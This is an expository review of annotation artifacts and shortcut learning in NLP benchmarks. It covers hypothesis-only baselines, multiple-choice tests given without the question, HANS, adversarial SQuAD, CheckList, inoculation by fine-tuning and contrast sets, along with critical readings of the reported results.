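Gururangan and colleagues call patterns like these annotation artifacts because the people who wrote the items introduced them. SNLI's instructions to those writers may have encouraged some of them. The example about the two dogs in those instructions uses "animals" and "outdoors" in its entailed sentence and the purpose clause "to catch a stick" in its neutral one.

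Length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Each cue alone helps only a little, since even the most predictive words are fairly rare, but fastText could combine many cues.

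Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural model on only the hypotheses of ten NLI datasets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 69.0 | 34.3 |
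| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | Workers wrote them | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates filled from existing annotations | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| DPR | A pronoun replaced by one of two nouns | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The gains were largest on datasets where workers wrote the hypotheses, but SPR has the same problem even though workers didn't write its hypotheses. On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result for a model given both the premise and the hypothesis, which was 80.6%.

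Some of this success may come from knowledge of the world rather than from artifacts. Without seeing the premise, most readers would guess that the SPR hypothesis "The judge was aware of the dismissing" is true, because judges usually know what they dismiss. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge may be part of understanding language, even if it goes against the spirit of NLI. They object to success that comes from statistical irregularities in the data, such as SNLI's link between certain words and labels.

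### Easy and hard items

A hypothesis-only score describes the dataset. To see what it implies for models that read both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set in two. Items that fastText had labeled correctly without the premise were "easy", and the rest were "hard". They then retrained three leading NLI models on the full training data. The best of them, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Since 67% of the items are easy, its overall accuracy should be

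0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 ≈ 86.6,

which is close to the 86.5% they report. About two thirds of DIIN's errors fall on the hard third of the test set. The other two models had similar gaps of 21 and 23 points.

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models "rely heavily" on artifacts, but DIIN's 72.7% accuracy on the hard items is far above the third that guessing would give. A model that had learned only fastText's rule would score zero on these items, because they are by definition the ones fastText gets wrong. DIIN must have used something else on most of them, probably the premise. The gap may also have another explanation, since an item whose wording is unusual for its label may simply be more difficult, or its label may be wrong.

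Changing the premise tests reliance on the hypothesis more directly. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 model similar to BERT, on SNLI. It scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They picked test items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, in which the girl is walking an ox in a lush green field. They changed the label to entailment by writing a new premise in which the ox is carrying her through the Sahara.

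A model that looked only at the hypothesis would give the same answer both times. RoBERTa gave the new correct answer on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items, while the word-counting model managed 16% even though it saw both sentences. RoBERTa was right on 90% of the items that changed from contradiction to entailment but on only 42% of those that changed from neutral to entailment. These figures are rough because there were only 50 items of each type, but 42% is clearly lower than the scores on the other types, which were all at least 76%.

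Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline shows only that a full model might be ignoring the premise. Their results suggest that RoBERTa usually used the premise, though the hypothesis sometimes overrode it.

### Training against the shortcut

A hypothesis-only model can also help developers train a full model that depends less on the hypothesis. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, tried this on SNLI with a small model of 14 million parameters. Mathew first trained a copy on the hypotheses alone, then trained the full model with less weight on the items about which that copy was confident. The weight of an item was

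w = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε),

where c is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to any label and ε is a small constant.

The full model's accuracy was 89.10%, slightly below the 89.30% it reached after ordinary training, a difference of about 20 of the 9,824 items. The share of items on which it agreed with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. That share should not fall to zero, because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter was right.

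This is weak evidence that the method works. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others, and the higher figure does not fit the other results. If that model were right on 57.7% of items and the full model wrong on 10.9%, both would be right on at least 46.8%, but the reported agreement is only 45.00%. If the lower figure is correct, the hypothesis-only model was much worse than fastText and missed many of the artifacts that the training was supposed to counteract.

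The formula is also flawed because it reduces the weight of every item on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, even when that model is wrong. The items it confidently gets wrong could be the most useful for training the full model not to rely on the shortcut. Mathew reports a gain from 78.9% to 82.7% on 150 test items with negation and overlapping words, but that is about six items.

### Reading comprehension with half the input

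Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, extended the test to five benchmarks in which a model answers questions about a passage. They hid the question by pairing each passage with a random question, and hid the passage by replacing it with random words and scattering the possible answers among them. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other benchmarks.

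| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and chooses one of ten words to fill the gap in the next sentence. One model did slightly better on missing verbs without the story than with it. But it scored 35.0% on missing names with the full input, less than half the score of the stronger model in the same comparison, so the verb result may be partly due to the model's weakness rather than the test. bAbI is a set of 20 tasks with artificial stories that use a vocabulary of about 150 words. Models that saw only the passage, without the question, scored above 50% on 14 of the tasks.

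Who-did-What asks which person a news sentence is about. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models had memorised facts about particular people. The CNN dataset replaces names with neutral codes, and it was harder to answer from half the input. They call SQuAD, which did best in these tests, "unusually carefully-designed".

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) warn against reading too much into a partial-input baseline's failure, because the baseline can only find patterns in the part of the input it sees. They demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis, so that the pair determined the label.

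| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so neither code word alone predicts the label. A model given only the hypothesis or only the premise therefore can't use the codes, but a model given both can score 100% without understanding any English.

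Nobody builds a real dataset this way, so Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the original SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, so one word closed 15% of the gap to a perfect score. For example, the model with the extra noun correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when that noun was "camera". In SNLI's captions, children near cameras tend to smile. Feng and colleagues call the noun an artifact because they consider it useless to a person. This is debatable, since a person who had to guess might reason in much the same way, but few would call such a guess inference from the premise.

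### BERT and the word "not"

The best-known case of a model losing its apparent ability once researchers removed the cues comes from the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. In this task, a model reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses between two warrants, the unstated assumptions that could connect them. For example, the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" comes with the reason that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, in which case the same reason would support the opposite claim.

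BERT's best run scored 77%, just three points below the average for people untrained in the task. This result surprised Niven and Kao (2019, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*) because the task requires world knowledge that the items don't supply. In the Google example, a reader has to know what a search engine is and how consumer choice bears on monopoly.

Niven and Kao looked for words that predicted the correct warrant and measured each word's coverage and productivity. Coverage is the share of items in which the word occurs in one warrant but not the other. Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the word is correct. The strongest single word was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% over the whole dataset. Someone who picked the warrant with "not" when only one contained it, and otherwise guessed, would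 be right about 57% of the time (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). On the test set, where the productivity of "not" was only 52%, the same rule would score less than 52%, so the word alone cannot explain BERT's 77%. Niven and Kao also found other cues, mostly common words such as "is" and "do", and report that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

Next they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason. A person could not do this task, since there is no argument left to complete, but BERT's best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% to get 77% and conclude that cues account for BERT's entire performance. This sum is only approximate, because it uses the best of 20 runs in each condition, and with only 1,210 training items the results varied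 widely. In five of the 20 full-input runs, BERT barely learned anything. The median scores show a similar pattern, though, at 71.2% with the full input and 67.5% with warrants alone.

Because the wrong warrant makes the reason support the opposite claim, Niven and Kao could copy each item, negate the claim and swap the correct and incorrect warrants. If the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", for example, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. In the resulting dataset, each warrant is right once and wrong once, so any rule based only on the warrants must score 50%. BERT's best run fell to 53% on this dataset, and its average was 50%.

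Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their results support this well for the models they tested, since even a modest grasp of the arguments should have raised the average above 50%. They are weaker evidence about what BERT could learn from better data. Niven and Kao describe training on the original items, where the cues worked, although they mention adversarial training data in a table caption. In a footnote, they report that BERT beats chance after training on the negated items, which they attribute to cues that combine words in the claim with words in the warrant. Balancing the warrants would not remove such cues, just as a hypothesis-only model would not find the code words of Feng and colleagues.

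### Multiple-choice tests without the question

Prompted models have had less chance to learn the habits of one group of workers, but many of their tests are multiple-choice, and the options can reveal the answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four open models the options without the question, after a few solved examples that also left out the question. They used MMLU, the school science test ARC, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the models did significantly better than always choosing the letter that was most often correct. LLaMA-2 did best, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped.

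The researchers tested three explanations, the first being that the models had memorised the answers. They kept the question but replaced all four options with the correct one, or left them blank, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. No model did much better than the baseline. This makes exact memorisation unlikely, though the test would miss a model that had trained on the same items with the options in another order.

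A second possibility was that some options look right on their own. The researchers had the models judge each option separately as true or false, then converted the judgments into a score comparable with accuracy. For example, a model that accepted the correct option and two others scored a third. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than when the models saw all the options together, so the models must have benefited from comparing options.

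The third explanation was that a model can work out the missing question. When asked to write a question for the options and then answer it, the models did about as well on ARC and MMLU as when they chose an option directly. The researchers examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 had chosen the right answer on ARC and its invented question made sense with the options. In 42% of these cases, the invented question had the same meaning as the original.

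This result complicates the case against multiple-choice tests. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give an example in *BenchMarker* of an item whose options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might use a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might guess that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to recycle, and answer that question. In the second case, it has used much of the knowledge the item was meant to test.

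In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) looked for both kinds of behaviour in newer models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. All 12 models beat chance without seeing the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% accuracy on ARC. In the 180 reasoning texts the researchers read, the models sometimes relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When a model guessed a question on ARC and chose the right option, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option.

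These texts are not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, although they passed several checks. In more than 90% of cases, for instance, GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the items in training. In one case they confirmed a shortcut by editing the item. The hidden question asked what could demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and a model chose "car engine" because the other options (a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle) belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

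*BenchMarker* turns this distinction into a rule. It flags an item if three strong models, by majority vote, choose the right option without seeing the question, and the question they infer does not match the original. It flagged 21% of the items in one of the 12 datasets it audited. Another model decides whether the questions match. That model agreed with human judgments 82% of the time on a sample, so individual flags can be wrong.

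A model that correctly infers a hidden question may have seen it in training, which would be contamination. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 current models on medical exams and found that the strongest could reconstruct about 25% of the hidden questions from the four answer options. Models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher on the ordinary exam. Either medical knowledge or memory of the test items could explain this pattern.

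These studies all measured how prompted models use the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined how much the options reveal about the answer to a model trained on them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without the question, and tested it on items it had not seen.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Fine-tuned on options alone (%) |
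|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |

Three of these benchmarks are revisions meant to be harder or cleaner than the originals. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question where MMLU has four, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong ones, and the classifier could often tell them from the right one. TruthfulQA v2 cut the options to two after other researchers showed that choosing the odd one out worked on the first version. GoldenSwag is a filtered subset of HellaSwag. Prompted models do worse on it without the question, but the fine-tuned classifier did better on it than on all of HellaSwag, where it scored 87%.

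Like the hypothesis-only results, these figures show what a model could exploit. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% when prompted with MMLU-Pro's answer options alone, and Chandak and colleagues note that a model does not necessarily use such cues when it can also see the question.

Answer matching removes the options from multiple-choice questions. A model answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the reference. One study compared the two formats on mathematics problems whose answers a program could verify. It measured each format's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a small model as the checker, while multiple choice scored 0.26. Most of the errors in multiple choice came from items where the model picked the right option but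 could not produce the answer itself.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by over 20% when models had to answer without the options, and the ranking of several models changed. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one, even for a reader who takes no shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues also had to discard more than half of the questions because they made no sense without the options or had several correct answers, and most of the remaining questions were in science and mathematics. The researchers did not test whether a model could fool the checker with vague answers.

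Removing the options can also change the measured gap between models. In *From Small to Large*, smaller models trailed larger ones from the same providers by 10.1 points on multiple choice and by 13.4 points without options. The gap widened for all six providers.

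## Test sets written to defeat known shortcuts

A partial-input baseline can show that a shortcut exists, but not that a model uses it when it sees the whole item. Researchers can test for that more directly with a challenge set. They guess a shortcut that a model might have learned, write items on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer, and compare the model's score on those items with its ordinary test score.

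A model that has to recognise correctly nested brackets might only check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) distinguishes the two rules with sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each but are not correctly nested.

Results on language are harder to interpret, because a model can fail an item just because it is difficult or strange. Researchers therefore check whether people can answer the items and whether the model's errors match those the shortcut would produce. Nearly all the models in the studies below date from 2016 to 2019, so their scores don't indicate how well models in 2026 would do.

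### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that SQuAD models picked a sentence that shared many words with the question and took a suitable phrase from it. To test this, they added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it, and left the question and the correct answer unchanged. They illustrate the procedure with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

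1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program supplies a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
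4. Five crowd workers each correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

In the main test, Jia and Liang tried every surviving sentence on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer. In a milder test, they added one of the surviving sentences, chosen at random.

According to one paragraph, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. A version of BiDAF, a strong model of the time, answered correctly. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, the model answered "Jeff Dean".

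| F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions (2017) | Original | Random added sentence | Worst added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People (majority of three) | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

No model scored above 47 in the main test. People lost 13 points, but much of that loss comes from keeping the worst of up to five results, which gives them up to five chances to make an ordinary slip. They lost only 3.4 points when the added sentence was chosen at random. When the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely took the wrong answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

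The questions that the BiDAF model still answered correctly also suggest that it was matching words. Of these questions, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Jia and Liang call the weakness overstability, meaning that a model treats two sentences alike even when a changed word gives them different meanings.

### HANS and three rules for inference

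McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied the same design to NLI. They suspected that models were relying on three rules, each of which predicts entailment from the form of the sentences alone.

| Rule | Predict entailment if the hypothesis | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
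| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Learning these rules helps a model fit the MultiNLI training set, where 2,158 items follow the lexical-overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. The rule is therefore right 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation.

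The HANS dataset (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) has 30,000 items, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the items. McCoy and colleagues chose words that make every sentence plausible, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just for being odd. They combined "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single "non-entailment" label, so random guessing between the two remaining labels gives 50% accuracy.

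"Right for the Wrong Reasons" reports results for four models trained on MultiNLI: decomposable attention, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which uses the grammatical structure of each sentence; and BERT.

| Model (2019 results, %) | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Non-entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
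| Decomposable attention | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

Random guessing would score around 50% on the non-entailed items. Scores near zero mean the models almost always answered "entailment", as the rules predict. Fine-tuned models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) still gave that answer on 94.7% of HANS items.

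BERT was right on 39% of items like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on items that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Yet earlier tests had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to find the subject. McCoy and colleagues infer that BERT had the grammatical information but had not learned from MultiNLI to use it for inference.

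HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, even after the researchers excluded more than half of them for missing simple control items. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers scored about the same on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed items (77%), so the three rules probably do not explain their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new items from the HANS templates. BERT's score rose to 100% in all six groups, and its MultiNLI accuracy did not fall. To find out whether it had just memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects without having seen that template, but 0% on passive premises that do entail the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported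 the authors". It had got all of these right before the extra training. The extra items still included passives that do not entail the hypothesis, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from them, which was to answer "non-entailment" to any passive premise.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Models with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in what they have learned. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Every run used the same pretrained BERT and the same training items, and only the random seed differed, which set the order of the items and the starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT.

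| Accuracy over 100 runs (%) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, non-entailed, lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| – swapped subject and object | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| – prepositional phrases | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| HANS, non-entailed, subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, non-entailed, constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 |

On MultiNLI, any two of the 100 runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. But on the lexical-overlap items, some runs almost always followed the shortcut, while others followed it only about half of the time.

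MultiNLI could hardly have revealed this difference, because so few of its items contradict the lexical-overlap rule. At the training set's rate of 261 in 392,702, the 9,815 development items would include six or seven such items. Getting all of them wrong would lower a model's accuracy by only about 0.07 percentage points.

The runs had the same design, pretraining and training items, so a better design or more training data cannot explain the differences between them, as it might in other comparisons between models. Their accuracy was also nearly identical, so it cannot show which rule a run had learned. It is less clear that any run had learned the correct rule, since even the best scored only 55% on the lexical-overlap items, where guessing gives 50%.

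Later evidence suggests the runs fall into two kinds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes "heuristic" runs that behaved as if word order did not matter and "generalizing" runs that made some use of grammar. It cites a study that found the two groups in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low error with higher error between them. Training that settles in one basin does not easily cross into the other.

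Such differences also make a single HANS score unreliable. The BERT model in the original HANS study scored 16% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap items, well below the average of 28% over the 100 runs. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) attributes the variation partly to the templates. Items from one template are so similar that a model tends to get most of them right or most wrong, so 1,000 of them give much less information than 1,000 unrelated items. The paper recommends reporting several runs. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of BERT still gave 84.61 ± 0.19% on MultiNLI and 9.53 ± 9.78% on the same HANS items.

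Larger models may vary less between random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained from different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones did not. However, this comparison used the models' next-word probabilities, and two models can predict similar words while using different rules on rare sentences.

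### CheckList

HANS and the distracting sentences each test for a weakness that somebody had already suspected. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried to make the search more systematic by adapting a method from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without looking at how it works inside. In their method, CheckList, the tester draws up a grid. The rows list abilities, such as handling negation, names, the order of events, or who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test.

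- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers, often from a template. "I didn't love the food" should count as negative.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the city in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect is known. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers before and after a change, so they also work on text that nobody has labeled.

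Ribeiro and colleagues tested models that were very accurate on ordinary benchmarks. BERT and RoBERTa scored 92.7% and 94.8% on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. On Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions have the same meaning, they scored 91.1% and 91.3%, both above GLUE's estimate of human performance. A larger BERT model had an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD.

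| Task | Test type | Item or change | BERT failures (%) | RoBERTa failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Sentiment | Invariance | Change a location | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Sentiment | Directional | Add a negative phrase | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Question pairs | Minimum functionality | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" (same) | 65.8 | 98.6 |
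| Question pairs | Minimum functionality | "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" / "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" (different) | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| Question pairs | Invariance | Swap two neighbouring letters | 18.2 | 12.0 |
| SQuAD | Minimum functionality | "Logan became a farmer before Danielle did." Who became a farmer last? | 82.9 | not tested |
| SQuAD | Minimum functionality | "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." Who is not an actor? | 100.0 | not tested |

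RoBERTa got nearly all the active and passive question pairs wrong, whether or not the two questions meant the same thing. A model that always gave the same answer would have passed one of those two tests. In November 2019, commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on 90% to 100% of items like the sentence about the plane, which was no better than BERT.

These tests come from a selection with high failure rates, so the rates are not typical of ordinary use. On SST-2 sentences that contain a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%, so checking those sentences separately would not have revealed the problem. Longer review sentences probably contain other clues to the writer's opinion that a short template leaves out.

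The method also helps experienced testers find problems they had missed. Microsoft's sentiment team already had its own tests for negation, but found many new errors in a five-hour CheckList session. In a small experiment, NLP practitioners who used the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs in two hours, while those without them found 2.2.

Some of the failures are explained by the training data. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but it was trained on SST-2, which has only positive and negative labels, so it had no examples of neutral sentences to learn from.

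### Missing ability or missing examples

That explanation might cover other failures too, including those on HANS. To test whether the data or the model is at fault, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models already trained on the original dataset and trained them a little further on items from the challenge set. If a model then does well on both tests, they conclude that the original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, they attribute the failure to the model. If the original score falls, the two datasets probably conflict, for example because one has artifacts that the other lacks.

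They tried this on adversarial SQuAD and on five sets of altered or specially constructed NLI items, using two models for each task. The NLI models were ESIM and decomposable attention.

| Challenge set | How it differs from the original | Gap after extra training | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Almost closes | Holds |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Almost closes | Holds |
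| Spelling errors | Misspells a word | Mostly remains | Holds |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | Mostly remains | Holds |
| Numerical reasoning | Uses pairs about quantities | Closes | Falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Adds a distracting sentence | About 60% closes | Falls |

Extra training on only 100 examples closed more than 90% of ESIM's gap on the word-overlap and negation sets, so those failures were poor evidence of a deep limit in the model. The length-mismatch result is weak evidence of such a limit, because ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on that set. The extra training also used at most 1,000 examples, so any remaining gap might have closed with more.

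A model may close the gap without gaining the ability. ESIM mastered the numerical set after training on 100 examples, which is hardly enough to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three rules about where "more than" and "less than" appear give the right label for 82% of that set. Jia and Liang had found a similar problem when they retrained BiDAF on passages with distracting sentences. Its F1 on their main test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when they used different fake answers and put the added sentence first. The model seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

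Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, therefore argue for training on one version of a phenomenon and testing on another, such as one with more complex grammar. The HANS experiments with missing templates partly do this, with mixed results. When *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tried inoculation on inference from tables, RoBERTa improved on the altered items but got worse on the original tests.

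The objection about missing training examples is a good reply to the claim that BERT's design cannot represent the difference between subject and object, and the retraining on HANS supports that reply. But the objection does not help to show that a particular trained model understands sentences because it scores 84% on MultiNLI. Whatever the cause, that model still gets "The judge called the lawyer" wrong, which most people get right without special training.

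Missing training examples do not explain every failure either. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger et al., 2019) defines a test as fair only if the training data are sufficient to support the generalisation it requires. Standard neural models failed even on artificial NLI datasets that provably met this condition. Only models designed to combine the premise and hypothesis piece by piece did well, and even those made some errors.

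## Small edits that change the correct answer: contrast sets

To make a contrast set, someone who knows the task well takes an item from an existing test set and makes one or more small edits to it, most of which change the correct answer. A model passes only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly. Most of the original words remain after an edit, so a model that relies on a shortcut based on those words will usually give the original answer even when the edit has made it wrong. Unlike a challenge set, a contrast set doesn't require researchers to guess first which shortcut a model might be using.

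### Minimal pairs and systematic gaps

The idea is older than NLP benchmarks. Linguists use minimal pairs, such as "bat" and "pat", to show that changing one sound can change a word's meaning. In AI the best-known minimal pairs are Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed as a test in 2011. A typical schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The reader has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "big". A system that ignores the adjective gives the same answer both times and gets one of the two right. Early collections were small because experts had to invent each schema from scratch. WinoGrande, a much larger successor, used crowd workers to write the items and a model to filter them.

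Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied the idea to existing test sets. They start from what they call systematic gaps, such as the near absence of "cat" from SNLI's entailed hypotheses. Language varies too much for anyone to fill every gap, so they add only examples that closely resemble some of the existing test items.

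### How experts build a contrast set

The definitions are geometric. Imagine every possible input as a point in space, with boundaries separating the regions that have different correct labels. For a test item x, Gardner and colleagues define the local decision boundary as

{(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε},

which is every input x′ within a distance ε of x, together with its correct label y′. A contrast set is any sample of these points, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the label of x. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. Gardner and colleagues give no formula for the distance d, because they think experts can judge which edits are small and still meaningful.

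One edit changes a question from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs. According to the paragraph, every U.S. president since John Adams in 1800 has lived in the White House. The edit replaces "Does the president live in the White House?" with "Did George Washington live in the White House?", which changes the answer from yes to no. Another edit comes from MATRES, where a model has to put two events in order. In the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut," changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events.

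Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators also write its contrast sets, working from a list of the phenomena they wanted to test. They advise against using crowd workers, who may not know which edits stay within the task. They also did not use models in the editing, because an editor who sees a model's answers tends to target that model's weaknesses, which would make the items less useful for judging other models.

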